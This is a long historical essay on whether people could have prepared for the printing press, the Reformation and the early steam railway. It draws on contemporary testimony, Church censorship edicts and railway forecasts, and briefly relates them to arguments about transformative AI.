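# Preparing for Technological Upheaval: What the Reformation, the Railway and Other Past Cases Can Teach

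## The question and the terms it needs

Historians, economists and forecasters study earlier technological upheavals partly to find out whether anyone could have prepared for them. They often discuss the printing press and the steam railway. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in the German city of Mainz around 1450, and printing helped to spread the Reformation, the split of western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches. The steam railway opened to the public in England in 1825 and over the following decades changed where people lived and how they kept time. Both cases now come up in arguments about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect such a change want to know what preparation achieved in the past.

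If you had lived shortly before printing or the railway spread, what could you have known, and what could you usefully have done? This is harder to answer than it looks, partly because "knowing" can mean several things here, and partly because we already know what happened in both cases.

### A short chronology

Gutenberg's press was at work in Mainz by the early 1450s, and by 1500 printers had carried the technique across Europe. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Dewar (1998) repeats an estimate that printers produced as many copies of books in those fifty years as scribes had in the previous thousand. He warns that reliable statistics are scarce and that the figure is only a rough order of magnitude. The Reformation dates from 1517, more than sixty years after the press began work, when Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology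 at Wittenberg, published his Ninety-five Theses against the Church's sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin).

The railway has a long prehistory too. The economic historian Joel Mokyr dates the first steam engine to 1709, more than a century before the Stockton and Darlington Railway, the first public line to use steam locomotives, opened in 1825. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first steam line between two cities, followed in 1830. Later changes came within a lifetime, so someone who was twenty in 1825 could have lived to see American railroads introduce standard time zones in 1883.

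### Arrival, effects, remedy

A person may foresee that a technology will come (arrival), what it will change (effects), or what action would help (remedy). These are separate achievements, so any case of supposed foresight should be judged on each.

The builders of ARPANET, the American government network from which the internet grew, could hardly have been wrong about its arrival, since they were building it. They installed the first node at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the autumn of 1969. But they predicted its effects poorly. They meant it for sharing computing power at a distance, and by its second year, Dewar recounts, users had turned it into a mail service. Because the builders had not expected mail, they had little reason to prepare for its misuse, and they had no remedy for the troubles Dewar lists on the network of the late 1990s, which include chain letters, viruses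 and advertisements posted to every discussion group at once.

A technology's effects are hard to foresee because they depend on much besides the technology itself. Chinese craftsmen had movable type of baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans had metal type in the thirteenth century, yet neither country went through anything like the Reformation. Dewar offers some reasons. Written Chinese needs thousands of characters, which made movable type impractical on a large scale. Korea acquired an alphabet in 1446, but its scholars and printers kept using Chinese characters. Even someone in Mainz who understood every detail of Gutenberg's press would have needed to know a good deal about scripts, readers and the politics of the German Church to say anything useful about its effects.

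Seeing the effects of a change clearly does not guarantee a remedy either. An essay on AI policy by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, gives a non-technological example. After the Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of England's population, the country's rulers could see that the surviving labourers wanted higher pay. They responded with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which froze wages in nearly all professions and threatened people who changed jobs with prison, but enforcement failed and wages rose.

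Which actions are useful also depends on who is preparing. A copyist in Mainz who learned in 1440 what was coming could have prepared very well by taking up another trade, but that would not have helped a bishop.

### Two senses of discontinuity

Writers on this subject often use the term "technological discontinuity", which is ambiguous. It can mean a jump in what a technology can do or a jump in its effects on society, in either case far larger than the earlier trend would suggest.

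The first kind of change is in performance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by a research group concerned with the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 represented roughly ten thousand years of progress in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but it probably changed the working lives of very few Parisians.

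The other sense is a break in social order. The R Street Institute explains it with two invented lives. Thomas Avery, born in Georgia in 1865, grows up ploughing with a mule and dies in 1945, after the atomic bomb. Mary Gonzalez, born in 1945, lives to see the internet and the beginnings of AI, but she spends all her eighty years among cars, public high schools, large corporations and wage labour. The institute sees a structural transformation only in Avery's lifetime. This standard is strict because the whole change must fit inside one life. The British Industrial Revolution might not meet it. Mokyr (1997) writes in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* that as late as 1830 one could travel through most of Britain without seeing a factory chimney, and that the modern sector employed perhaps a tenth of the labour force.

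The Reformation is a discontinuity only in the social sense. It was a movement in doctrine and church government, so there is no performance to plot on a graph. Printing helped to spread it, but how much more printing did is disputed. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, on whose 1979 book Dewar relies heavily, argued that print in an important sense caused the Reformation. She argued that printed editions of the Bible and the church fathers exposed worrying differences between texts, and that without them Luther might never have arrived at his theology. Historians had long accepted the weaker claim that printing spread Protestant doctrine and weakened the medieval Church. The weaker claim is enough here. Even if it is all we accept, an imaginary forecaster in 1450 would have had the difficult task of foreseeing a religious revolt as well as a machine.

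The Reformation may not have been a break for most people, even in the social sense. The R Street Institute imagines a German farmer, born in 1500, who might have lived through it without leaving his village or changing his daily routines. That is possible, but he would also have been twenty-four when the Peasants' War broke out and rebels across southern and central Germany quoted scripture against their lords. The example still shows that authority over churches can change hands while people go on ploughing much as before, so it matters which part of the social order someone claims was broken.

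### Reasoning from past cases

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case will resemble a past one in some respects because it already resembles it in others. Dewar's paper is a full-length example. He argues that the printing press was the first true means of one-to-many communication, and that networked computers are the first true means of many-to-many communication. He therefore expects the network age to bring changes as deep as those that followed printing, with unintended consequences outweighing intended ones. He also expects decades to pass before anyone sees the results clearly. He calls this "speculation of the highest order".

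Mokyr, speaking to economists a year earlier, was much less inclined to speculate. He told them that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct", and he thought them most dangerous in technology, where change is unpredictable, cumulative and irreversible. One of his examples is the sluggish wages of the late twentieth century, which resembled those of early industrial Britain but had at least partly different causes. British workers' real wages hardly improved until the mid-1840s, two generations after the great inventions, but in that period the population was growing fast, and wars and failed harvests held living standards down. The industrialised West of the 1990s had little natural population growth.

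Someone who distrusts single analogies can count cases instead. That requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often, or how fast, something happens. AI Impacts, for instance, assembled 38 trends in technology and found that 12 of them contained at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Someone still has to decide which cases belong in the class. Dewar puts printing and computer networks together in a class of two. Mokyr would probably not put printing in the same class as the Industrial Revolution. He describes the fifteenth century as an era of isolated breakthroughs that petered out, whereas the Industrial Revolution brought advances in products as varied as cotton, steel pens and canned food.

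Most such sets have a worse problem, selection by outcome, which means choosing cases because we know they turned out to matter and leaving out the ones that came to nothing. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figure of 12 in 38 as roughly an upper limit for trends in general. The question about printing and the railway has the same defect. Dewar notes that early projections were absurdly low for electronic computers and absurdly high for dirigibles. Nobody now asks how a prudent person should have prepared for the age of the airship, though it would have been a sensible question at the time. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, makes the problem worse, because people tend to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it happened.

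Two further terms describe how technologies come to have large effects. A second-order effect is a change that follows from people adapting to a technology, not from its direct use. For example, the direct use of railways is to carry goods and passengers. The 1883 time zones were a second-order effect, introduced because it was hard to run trains between towns that each kept their own time. The idea is old in the study of technology, and Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp (1969) devoted a book to it, *Second-order consequences*. Brookings' *With new technology challenges, remember we've been here before* attributes nearly all of the transformation of commerce and culture to such effects, with the press and the railroad as examples. That seems too strong for the railroad, where cheap transport was a large change in itself, but it fits the press better.

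A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the term and gives the steam engine as an example. Such technologies can be very slow to affect the economy. In Mokyr's account, steam did not have an enormous effect on the British economy before 1830 because the engine still needed refining and good alternatives were available. A technology's diffusion lag is the time between its first practical use and its wide effect. For steam, this lag was on the order of a century, so someone who correctly forecast its effect in 1750 could have died long before anyone could confirm the forecast.

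### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence is testimony from the time, such as letters, sermons, pamphlets and speeches. It is especially valuable because the writers did not know the outcome. But it over-represents people who could write, and later generations tend to repeat the remarks that proved brilliant or ridiculous. Ken Olsen, who ran the minicomputer maker DEC, is still famous for doubting that anyone needed a computer at home, and Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* mentions him. Thousands of duller opinions have been lost. Testimony can therefore establish that somebody foresaw a development, but it is poor evidence of how common such foresight was.

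Scored forecasts partly fix this, because someone takes a complete list of old predictions, including the forgettable ones, and marks each of them. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a hundred innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later rated fewer than half of them good and timely. "Good" is the panel's judgement, and another panel might have been more generous. Scoring a list of innovations also mostly tests whether the forecasters foresaw what would arrive, and is a much weaker test of whether they understood the effects or would have known what to do about them.

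Measuring the effects themselves requires statistical history, which compares prices, output or population before and after a technology spread, or between places that had it and places that did not. It can correct widely shared impressions. In one of AI Impacts' cases, for example, penicillin produced no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. But statistical history is limited by what the records cover. Mokyr complains that the output figures for the Industrial Revolution miss improvements in the quality of goods, from steam engines to street lights. Even good figures cannot show what people at the time expected.

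Early action is work on a technology's dangers done before the technology exists or before harm has appeared. Only the record of such action provides direct evidence about remedies. That record is hard to interpret because we cannot observe what would have happened without the action. If people prepared and the harm never came, the preparation may have worked, or the danger may never have been real, and telling these apart takes detailed knowledge of the case.

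Older studies that reasoned from printing or the railroad recorded their expectations, as Dewar did with printing, so we can check the method of analogy against what happened next. There are few such studies, and a handful of correct predictions could be luck. Experiments avoid the shortage of cases, since a psychologist can give randomly chosen groups different past cases to reason from and compare their conclusions. They are the cleanest test of whether an analogy changes what people think, but they are also the furthest from the real situation, because participants work on a short problem with little at stake, while the people who had to decide what to do about the press or the railway had years to think and a great deal to lose.

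## Printing and the Reformation: what people at the time expected and did

The surviving accounts of printing date from after Gutenberg's press was in use, so nearly all of them concern its effects. Most come from clergymen and scholars, whose expectations depended a good deal on how they used books. A bishop whose priests read from faulty prayer books had reason to welcome the press, while a monk who copied books for a living had reason to fear it.

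### Bishops who wanted identical books

Until the Council of Trent in the middle of the sixteenth century, Catholics had no common form of the Mass. Bishops set the text for their own dioceses, if anyone did, and struggled to keep it uniform even there. In 1457 Nicholas of Cusa, a famous scholar and Bishop of Brixen in the Alps, had his synod forbid any change to the mass books on pain of excommunication. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, counts him among the first to realise that printing could protect these texts. Giovanni Andrea Bussi, who edited texts for the first printers in Rome, reported that Nicholas had arranged for "this holy art" to come there from Germany, but Bussi had an obvious interest in giving the printers a distinguished patron.

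The best-documented enthusiast of printing is Rudolf of Scherenberg, Prince-Bishop of Würzburg. In 1477 he ordered a printed guide from which his priests could correct their own manuscripts, but 250 copies were still in stock six years later. He also tried a more direct approach, recruiting three printers from Strasbourg who in 1479 produced a new breviary, the book of daily prayers, for the whole diocese. Printed books already cost about half as much as handwritten ones in Germany, but Kawohl argues that Rudolf cared more about uniformity than price, since careful checking after printing used up much of the saving.

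The way people checked early printed books shows how new the idea of an identical copy was. When the diocese of Regensburg printed a mass book in 1485, its clergy proofread every copy separately and thanked God for the "divine miracle" that they all agreed. Two years later, readers in Freising also checked each copy of a new breviary, although they could have checked one and made the same corrections in all the others.

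Rudolf largely got what he wanted. Printers issued six more editions of the Würzburg breviary in the next 22 years. He also used the press for politics. During a feud with a noble family over an estate, he sent messengers to nearby cities with printed broadsheets and told them to read the text aloud before posting it. So a bishop already knew how to use print to reach the majority of people, who could not read.

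Rudolf also had some experience of religious revolt. In 1476 Hans Böhm, a young shepherd and musician, preached near Würzburg that God would abolish taxes and class distinctions. Without a printing press, he allegedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 before the authorities burned him at the stake. Nothing in Kawohl's account suggests that Rudolf considered what such a preacher might do with a press.

### A scholar, a scribe and an abbot

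Niccolò Perotti, a Latin scholar and Archbishop of Siponto, made the earliest known call for control of the press after finding Bussi's 1470 edition of Pliny's *Natural History* full of errors. He had thought printing a priceless gift to mankind, but now complained that men of slight learning could publish whatever they liked in hundreds of copies. He wanted the pope to appoint a competent scholar to supervise all texts printed in Rome, and according to History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, he had himself in mind.

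That account dates the letter to 1471 and says that Perotti sent it to the pope. John Monfasani, who studied the letter closely, puts it before August 1470, and TEXT-inc's catalogue entry *Commentariolus in prohemium Historiae naturalis Plinii* names the addressee as Francesco Guarnieri. Perotti's motive matters more than the date. History of Information's *Are we living through a media revolution* dates the Church's worry about what parishioners might read to 1471, presumably because of Perotti. But Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, finds that the letter had nothing to do with religion, morals or politics, and that Perotti wanted a better edition of Pliny.

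He was right that the press would spread bad texts quickly, and his own work soon became an example. In 1473 he edited Pliny for the same Roman firm, and a rival scholar, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting 275 passages and said that four hundred copies were evidence against him. Rome did not adopt the remedy. Pope Paul II took little interest in such quarrels and, as Bussi admitted, did not read the prefaces addressed to him. Venice adopted a version of it much later. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, the city left its printers almost uncontrolled until 1515, when Andrea Navagero became official reviser of books, concerned mainly with the quality of the texts.

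Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, had a more personal grievance. In 1473 or 1474 he sent the Doge, Venice's chief magistrate, a verse complaint along with a book of saints' lives that he had translated and copied. He wrote that printers had flooded the market with cheap and indecent books, so that girls read Ovid and learned to sin while honest scribes starved. He called writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print" and asked the Doge to suppress the presses.

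History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* suggests that falling prices may have bothered de Strata more than the printing of Ovid, since Venetian printers had so far issued mostly tame classics. He was a good witness on prices, and he was right that copying would decline as a trade, though it did so gradually. But his claim that the city had never had so few books, or so few people who wanted them, was plainly false. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* reports 176 editions in Venice's first five years of printing, 593 by 1480, and an estimated 4,000 or more by 1500. The Doge seems to have ignored de Strata.

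Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the Benedictine monastery of Sponheim, west of Mainz, made the most explicit forecast. He wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 for a fellow abbot who wanted his monks to go on copying. Trithemius granted that the press let people build a large library for a modest sum, but objected that parchment could last a thousand years while a paper book was unlikely to last more than two hundred. He left the verdict to posterity. He also predicted that printers would never print so much that scribes had nothing left to copy.

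Trithemius was wrong to doubt that paper would last. He had the treatise printed at Mainz in 1494, and 530 years later Benecchi (2024) based her text in *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème* mainly on that printing. He was right that many texts would remain in manuscript, but this did not keep the monks copying.

Trithemius supported printing, although some scholars have read his 1492 book as an attack on Gutenberg's invention. His argument there was largely about monks. Copying kept them from idleness and fixed scripture in their minds, which a press could not do. Elsewhere he called printing a "marvelous and hitherto unheard of art" (translation quoted on the blog Purple Motes). Benecchi notes that 19 of the 53 editions by his Mainz printer were Trithemius's own works, and Brann (1979), in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, ranks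 him among the most vigorous advocates of printing in his time. His case shows how easily readers can misjudge testimony when they take one text as its author's whole opinion.

### Licences before printing

The earliest known instances of press censorship, according to Monfasani, took place in Cologne. In 1478 the city fathers went to court to stop the sale of a printed book that challenged their authority. The next year Pope Sixtus IV authorised the University of Cologne, at its request, to police the local book trade.

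Berthold of Henneberg, Archbishop of Mainz, went further in an edict of 22 March 1485. He had seen mass books and works of doctrine in German in the hands of common people, and he blamed men who abused the "divine art of printing" out of vanity or greed. He argued that German was too poor a language to express what Greek and Latin authors had written, so translators would inevitably distort it. He also doubted that unlearned men and women could pick out the true meaning of scripture by themselves. The University Library of Bern's *Media change* describes the underlying fear that laymen might come to think themselves cleverer than their priests.

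The edict required doctors and masters from the universities of Mainz or Erfurt to examine and approve any German translation, on any subject, before it was printed. Translations already in print had to be examined before they were sold. Offenders faced excommunication, confiscation and fines. Berthold named no forbidden titles. Kawohl compares Berthold to a modern rights-holder who claims the power to license every translation because he speaks for the original authors, in this case Christ and the apostles.

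Berthold did not object to the printing press itself. Eight days earlier he had issued a decree on the enclosure of women, which the Mainz printer Peter Schoeffer published as a broadside, according to the Incunabula Short Title Catalogue's *Decree on the enclosure of women*. That May, Rudolf of Würzburg had the censorship edict itself printed and ordered it read from the pulpit.

The edict did not stop the printing of German Bibles. Printers in Augsburg, which lay within Berthold's church province, issued new ones in 1487 and 1490. As archbishop he had spiritual authority over dioceses from Chur in the Alps to Hildesheim in the north, but he ruled as a prince only around Mainz and Aschaffenburg. Elsewhere he could excommunicate a printer, but he needed a city council or another prince to seize the stock. Even for the great book fair at Frankfurt, near Mainz, he had to press the city council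 to appoint one or two doctors to inspect the books. Printing also kept spreading. Primary Sources on Copyright counts 17 European towns with presses in 1470, 121 in 1480 and 252 in 1500, 62 of them in the Holy Roman Empire.

Free Speech History's *First censorship of the press* records that Berthold set up a censorship commission in 1486 and that Pope Innocent VIII followed in 1487 with a bull requiring approval before printing. The bull gave the scheme papal authority, but it still depended on local officials to read the books and local rulers to punish the printers. In 1501 Alexander VI sent similar orders to the German archbishops, which suggests that the earlier bull had not worked.

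Leo X extended the system in May 1515. Before a book could be printed, his vicar and the papal court's theologian had to approve it in Rome, and the bishop and the local inquisitor had to approve it elsewhere. They had to read promptly and charge nothing, and Leo provided no new staff to help them. A printer who went ahead without approval faced the public burning of the books, a fine of a hundred ducats towards the new St Peter's basilica, a year's ban from printing and excommunication.

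Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) argues that Leo could not control a widely dispersed technology, so he tried to control its output instead, and that modern governments should likewise concentrate on AI's effects. This reading seems too generous to the decree. Leo required permission before printing, so his censors had to recognise a dangerous book before it had any effect. And because the presses were so dispersed, their output was hard to control too.

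### What the Church was preparing for

Leo issued the decree with the approval of the Fifth Lateran Council, a general council of the Church that met in Rome from May 1512 to March 1517. The council's agenda is the best evidence of what Church leaders thought they had to prepare for.

Pope Julius II had called the Lateran council chiefly to defeat a rival council at Pisa, which the King of France and a few dissident cardinals supported. Popes had feared councils for a century because a council at Constance had deposed popes in 1415 and 1417. The Lateran council ended the Pisan schism, and Leo settled with France over church appointments. The bishops affirmed, against certain philosophers, that the individual soul is immortal. In December 1516 they forbade preachers to announce fixed dates for the coming of Antichrist or the Day of Judgement. At their last session, on 16 March 1517, they approved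 a tax on the clergy to pay for a crusade against the Turks.

The bishops' concerns were reasonable. The Turks were a real danger and besieged Vienna twelve years later. The bishops also knew that the Church had faults and passed several measures to reform the papal court, though with little effect. They had evidently noticed printing too, but they treated it as one of many matters of discipline. They expected the next great division of the Church to come from kings and cardinals. Instead, Martin Luther, a professor at a new university in Saxony, began it seven and a half months after they went home.

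### From a Latin dispute to a mass movement

On 31 October 1517 Luther sent his theses against indulgences to Albrecht of Brandenburg, who now held Berthold's old office as archbishop of Mainz. The indulgence was paying for St Peter's and, less openly, for the debts Albrecht had run up to become archbishop. Printers had served the indulgence trade from the start of printing, and those in Mainz were already producing indulgence forms in 1454.

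Luther wrote the theses in Latin, as short propositions for scholars to debate. Berthold's edict covered only translations into German, so it would not have applied to them even if it had still been in force. By the end of the year printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel had issued their own editions. Luther was surprised, and in March 1518 he told a friend in Nuremberg that he had meant to consult a few learned neighbours and had not wanted the theses to circulate so widely. He added that this was a poor way to instruct ordinary people, and that he would have put some points differently if he had known how far the theses would spread.

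Luther then wrote for ordinary people. The first of his many pamphlets for them, *Sermon on Indulgence and Grace*, came out that spring. It set out his case in plain German in about twenty short paragraphs and ran to more than a dozen editions within the year.

Most of these editions were reprints that Luther had not arranged, which explains much of the speed. An eight-page pamphlet needed little paper and a day or two at the press, so a printer could recover his money almost at once. When a copy reached a new town, a printer there could reset the type and sell to his own region without carting books across Germany, and he owed the author nothing. Printers already did this with any title that sold. Primary Sources on Copyright notes that even papal and imperial privileges could not protect the Venetian publisher Aldus Manutius from people who copied his bestsellers. The practice helped Luther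 because he wanted readers more than money.

Reprinting spread the text, but most Germans could not read it. Clergy who agreed with Luther preached from the pamphlets, and literate people read them aloud in taverns and homes. Artists added woodcuts that needed little explanation. Salzberg (2008), in *From Printshop to Piazza*, describes pamphlets and fliers as the printed matter most accessible to the wider public in sixteenth-century Venice, and the same was probably true in German towns.

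Luther's opponents gave him new occasions to publish. After Leo threatened him with excommunication in June 1520, he published an appeal in German to the nobility, urging lay rulers to reform the Church because the clergy would not. The first printing of some 4,000 copies sold out within weeks. His German New Testament, published in September 1522, let readers check a priest's claims against the text, which was nearly what Berthold had feared.

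In May 1521 Emperor Charles V banned Luther's works in the Edict of Worms. Luther's own prince, Frederick of Saxony, did not enforce it, and printers in Wittenberg kept printing them. Duke George enforced a ban in the neighbouring duchy. By 1524 the council of Leipzig was complaining to him on behalf of the city's printers, who were losing their living because they could not sell Luther's works and nobody wanted the Catholic books they had in stock. Readers could still buy Luther's works from towns outside the duchy.

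New churches formed where city councils and princes, for reasons of their own, appointed evangelical preachers, closed monasteries and took over church property. Pamphlets alone did not create them. History of Information reports that Luther's skilful use of print "has been credited as a crucial factor", a common view, and economists have since tried to estimate how much a local press mattered. The sequence of events supports at least the claim that print carried the dispute to more towns than any archbishop could police.

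### The Index of 1559

Four decades after the theses, Pope Paul IV issued the Roman Index of Prohibited Books, which named the authors and titles that Catholics could not print, sell or own. It banned the complete works of many authors, including the Dutch scholar Erasmus, who had died a Catholic, and everything printed by a long list of suspect printers. Customs officers and booksellers could now look up a book's name instead of judging its doctrine, which was a practical improvement on Berthold's scheme. But a book had to attract attention before anyone could list it.

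The Index of Forbidden Books had a marked effect where Catholic rulers cooperated. By the end of the 1560s, Italian printers had almost stopped issuing the Bible in Italian. The Index had no force in Protestant territory, where printers were producing most of the forbidden books. Even loyal Catholics found it excessive, and Rome replaced it with a milder version in 1564. Compliance could also be lax. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship* describes how the monks of Einsiedeln, a Swiss abbey, kept forbidden books on the ordinary shelves and left them out of the catalogue.

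Rome also began to compete. Sachet's *Publishing for the Popes* recounts how the papacy brought in Paolo Manuzio, the son of Aldus, and set up a press supervised by four cardinals. The bishops of the 1470s would have recognised the idea of printing authorised texts for the faithful, but the press came rather late for much of Germany.

### Did printing cause all this?

Writers have long agreed that printing mattered. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the state of the world. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2025), from the popular history podcast History of the Germans, remarks that almost everybody agreed, but that Eisenstein, in the 1970s, was the first to properly ask how printing had done so. In her afterword *Revisiting the Printing Revolution* (2012), Eisenstein recalls that the long reading lists of her student years rarely mentioned the subject.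 She did not have the internet in mind when she finished her book, and the main innovation she was thinking of was the photocopier.

Eisenstein argued that print helped make both the Reformation and modern science possible by allowing knowledge to accumulate. Scribes introduce new errors when they copy a book, so texts tend to become less accurate as they are recopied. A printer makes hundreds of nearly identical copies, which scholars in different cities can compare and correct, and the next edition can include their corrections.

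In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns objected that Eisenstein had credited the printing press with a reliability that people had to achieve. Early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work and made corrections in the middle of a run, so two copies of one edition could differ. Johns argued that readers came to trust print only because booksellers, guilds and learned societies worked for generations to make it trustworthy. His evidence came mainly from seventeenth-century England. In a 2002 exchange in the *American Historical Review*, Eisenstein replied that her subject was the change from copying by hand to printing, which Johns had largely passed over. Johns maintained that one cannot separate the effects of print from what people did with it.

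The fifteenth-century testimony partly supports each of them. Perotti found the press unreliable, and the dioceses of Regensburg and Freising did not trust an edition until someone had checked every copy, much as Johns would expect. But Calderini could cite four hundred copies as evidence only because they all contained the same mistakes, and no critic of a manuscript could have done that. Printing seems to have made public correction much easier, though scholars still had to do the correcting. This is a fairly hopeful conclusion for anyone thinking about preparation, because it means people had some influence over what the press became.

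In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025), a historian of art and books, disputes the slogan in her title. She hears it constantly from promoters of AI, who reason that since the press freed people's minds, AI will do something similar. Critics usually question the claim about AI, but Drimmer questions the claim about printing. She points out that pressing marks onto a surface is as old as the cylinder seals of Mesopotamia. The press could achieve nothing without paper, roads and people who could already read, and German businessmen would hardly have invested in it if they had seen no customers. She adds that democratization means extending political rights, not selling more of a commodity, and that much of what printers sold was rubbish.

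Drimmer's point about readers is sound, and it is close to the reason movable type had such different results in Korea. Her argument about the word "democratized" is weaker. Most people who use it mean only that more people gained access to books, and Drimmer accepts that printing made words on paper cheaper and let more people own them. Brookings, for example, writes that cheap printing freed information from "the priestly and powerful". Complaints from critics at the time are also evidence that access widened. De Strata complained that anyone could buy the new books, and Berthold that common people were handling the mysteries of religion.

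But wider access does not show that the results were good, and the slogan depends on that inference. The indulgence trade used cheap print as readily as Luther did, and both his supporters and his opponents printed abuse. So anyone who expects AI to spread knowledge in the same way still has to say who will use it and for what.

### How well did contemporaries do?

We can say little about whether people foresaw the arrival of printing, because our witnesses wrote after it had arrived. They could still have foreseen how far it would spread, but most would-be censors planned as if a few learned men could keep up with everything printed. Trithemius thought harder than most about the long run, but even he worried about how long the paper would last.

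People at the time predicted the effects of printing better than one might expect. Perotti saw that errors would multiply, de Strata that scribes would lose their living, and Berthold that laypeople would read scripture and draw their own conclusions. Berthold came closest to predicting the Reformation, thirty-two years before it began. But he expected the trouble to come from ignorant readers and greedy translators, and he appointed doctors and masters, some of them from Erfurt, as censors to prevent it. Luther, who took his master's degree at Erfurt in 1505 and became a doctor of theology in 1512, would have qualified as a censor by Berthold's standard.

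People at the time did worst at finding remedies. Brookings quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon who warned, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." He may have understood the danger very well, but he offered no way to root out the presses. They operated in 252 towns under dozens of rulers, many of whom liked having them, and this also weakened every scheme that required approval before printing.

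A better remedy may have been available, though it had little to do with printing. In 1513 two Venetian hermits, Paolo Giustiniani and Pietro Querini, sent Leo X a long memorandum urging him to reform the clergy and let people have scripture in their own languages. They do not seem to have foreseen someone like Luther, but if Leo had followed their advice, such a person might have found fewer people ready to listen, whatever the printers did. We cannot know, because the council closed without adopting most of their proposals.

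## The railway: what people at the time expected and did

For railways, unlike printing, we have forecasts from before the technology arrived. Horses had long pulled coal waggons along rails in the mining districts, so people could imagine a general system of steam railways before anyone had built one, and several published their plans. Promoters also needed permission to build, which in Britain came from Parliament. To get it, they had to state in writing what a line would cost and earn, and we can compare those figures with the line's later accounts.

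### Three plans for a network

The earliest of these plans came from Thomas Gray, of Leeds. In *Observations on a General Iron Rail-Way*, first published in 1820, he promised to "supersede the necessity of horses in all public vehicles" and called roads, canals and coasting ships "pitiful methods of conveyance". He wanted steam lines between all the major cities. According to the Grolier Club's catalogue entry for the book, the later British network matches much of his proposal.

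Gray was less reliable on the machinery. In 1824, according to Grace's Guide's *Thomas Gray (1787-1848)*, he proposed a line from London to Edinburgh with a rack rail, a toothed rail that a cogwheel on the engine grips. A year later, the Stockton and Darlington Railway's engines ran on smooth rails. Canals and coasting ships kept much of their heavy freight for decades, and the country needed more horses than before because people and parcels still had to get to the station.

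Charles Maclaren, who edited the Edinburgh newspaper *The Scotsman*, had a better argument. In 1824, according to Railscot's *Scotsman*, he predicted that railways would stop being feeders for canals and become an independent network worked by steam. He argued that they would outperform canals wherever speed mattered, relying on the French physicist Coulomb's finding that friction between solid surfaces is about the same at any speed. Apart from air resistance, a train therefore needs roughly the same pull at twenty miles an hour as at two. The resistance of water rises with the square of the speed, so a barge that goes ten times as fast meets a hundred times the resistance.

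The Spectator explained the principle in December 1829, saying that a train needs no greater "power" at the higher speed. This is wrong in the modern sense of the word. The pull is the same, but the engine has to exert it over ten times the distance every minute, which takes ten times the power. The locomotives of 1824 could not supply that, and Maclaren's argument did not show when they would.

Friedrich List, a political economist who had returned from exile in America, published a plan in 1833 for railways across the whole of Germany, beginning with a line from Leipzig to Dresden. Germany was then a confederation of thirty-nine states, and he expected railways and free trade to bind them into a nation. The Leipzig to Dresden line opened in full in April 1839 and made money. Later main lines followed many of his routes, and the network helped prepare the unification of 1871. List wanted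 a single plan, but the states built to suit themselves, though faster than many of their neighbours. He also hoped that railways would favour defenders and so discourage war, but the Prussian army used them to mass troops against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

We remember these three men because the railways came, but other people were just as sure of a different future. According to a fifteen-page pamphlet described in Irish Waterways History, railways would never pay, and steam carriages for twenty people would run on the roads instead, with a cottage every mile for three road police. A careful reader at the time might have found it hard to tell which plan was sound.

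### What the Liverpool and Manchester expected to carry

The merchants behind the Liverpool and Manchester Railway wanted to move goods more cheaply than the canals allowed. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, notes that an early prospectus did not mention passengers as a source of revenue, while a later one assumed that half of coach passengers would switch to the train. Samuel Smiles, the biographer of the line's engineer, George Stephenson, also writes in an extract on The Peel Web, a history site, that the promoters relied almost entirely on coal, cotton and timber. They expected roughly 400 passengers a day but were carrying about 1,200 soon after the line opened in September 1830.

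An early report, also on The Peel Web, helps explain the difference. The journey had taken four hours by coach and took an hour and three quarters by train. The cheapest seat fell from 5s. to 3s. 6d. All but one of the coaches stopped running. For every ten people who had gone by coach, the trains carried 22 in winter and 17 or 18 in summer. On either count, the company had at least three times the passengers it had allowed for.

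The railway carried less goods traffic than expected. The canal company cut its charges to match the railway's and improved its service. Its boats went straight from the Liverpool docks to the Manchester warehouses, while anyone who sent cotton by rail had to cart it at both ends. In the first half of 1831 passengers brought in about twice as much money as goods, and in 1838 the two were still only about equal.

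The company also badly underestimated costs. Stephenson's estimate of February 1825, held in the National Archives, allowed £16,920 for bridges and other masonry. The American edition of a pamphlet by Walker, Rastrick and colleagues, engineers who had argued over how to power the line, gives the actual cost of the bridges alone as £108,565. Parliament had rejected the 1825 route, so these were not quite the same bridges, but the whole line also cost about two and a half times the £510,000 that the company first expected. The company still paid good dividends because it had underestimated passenger traffic as badly as it had underestimated costs.

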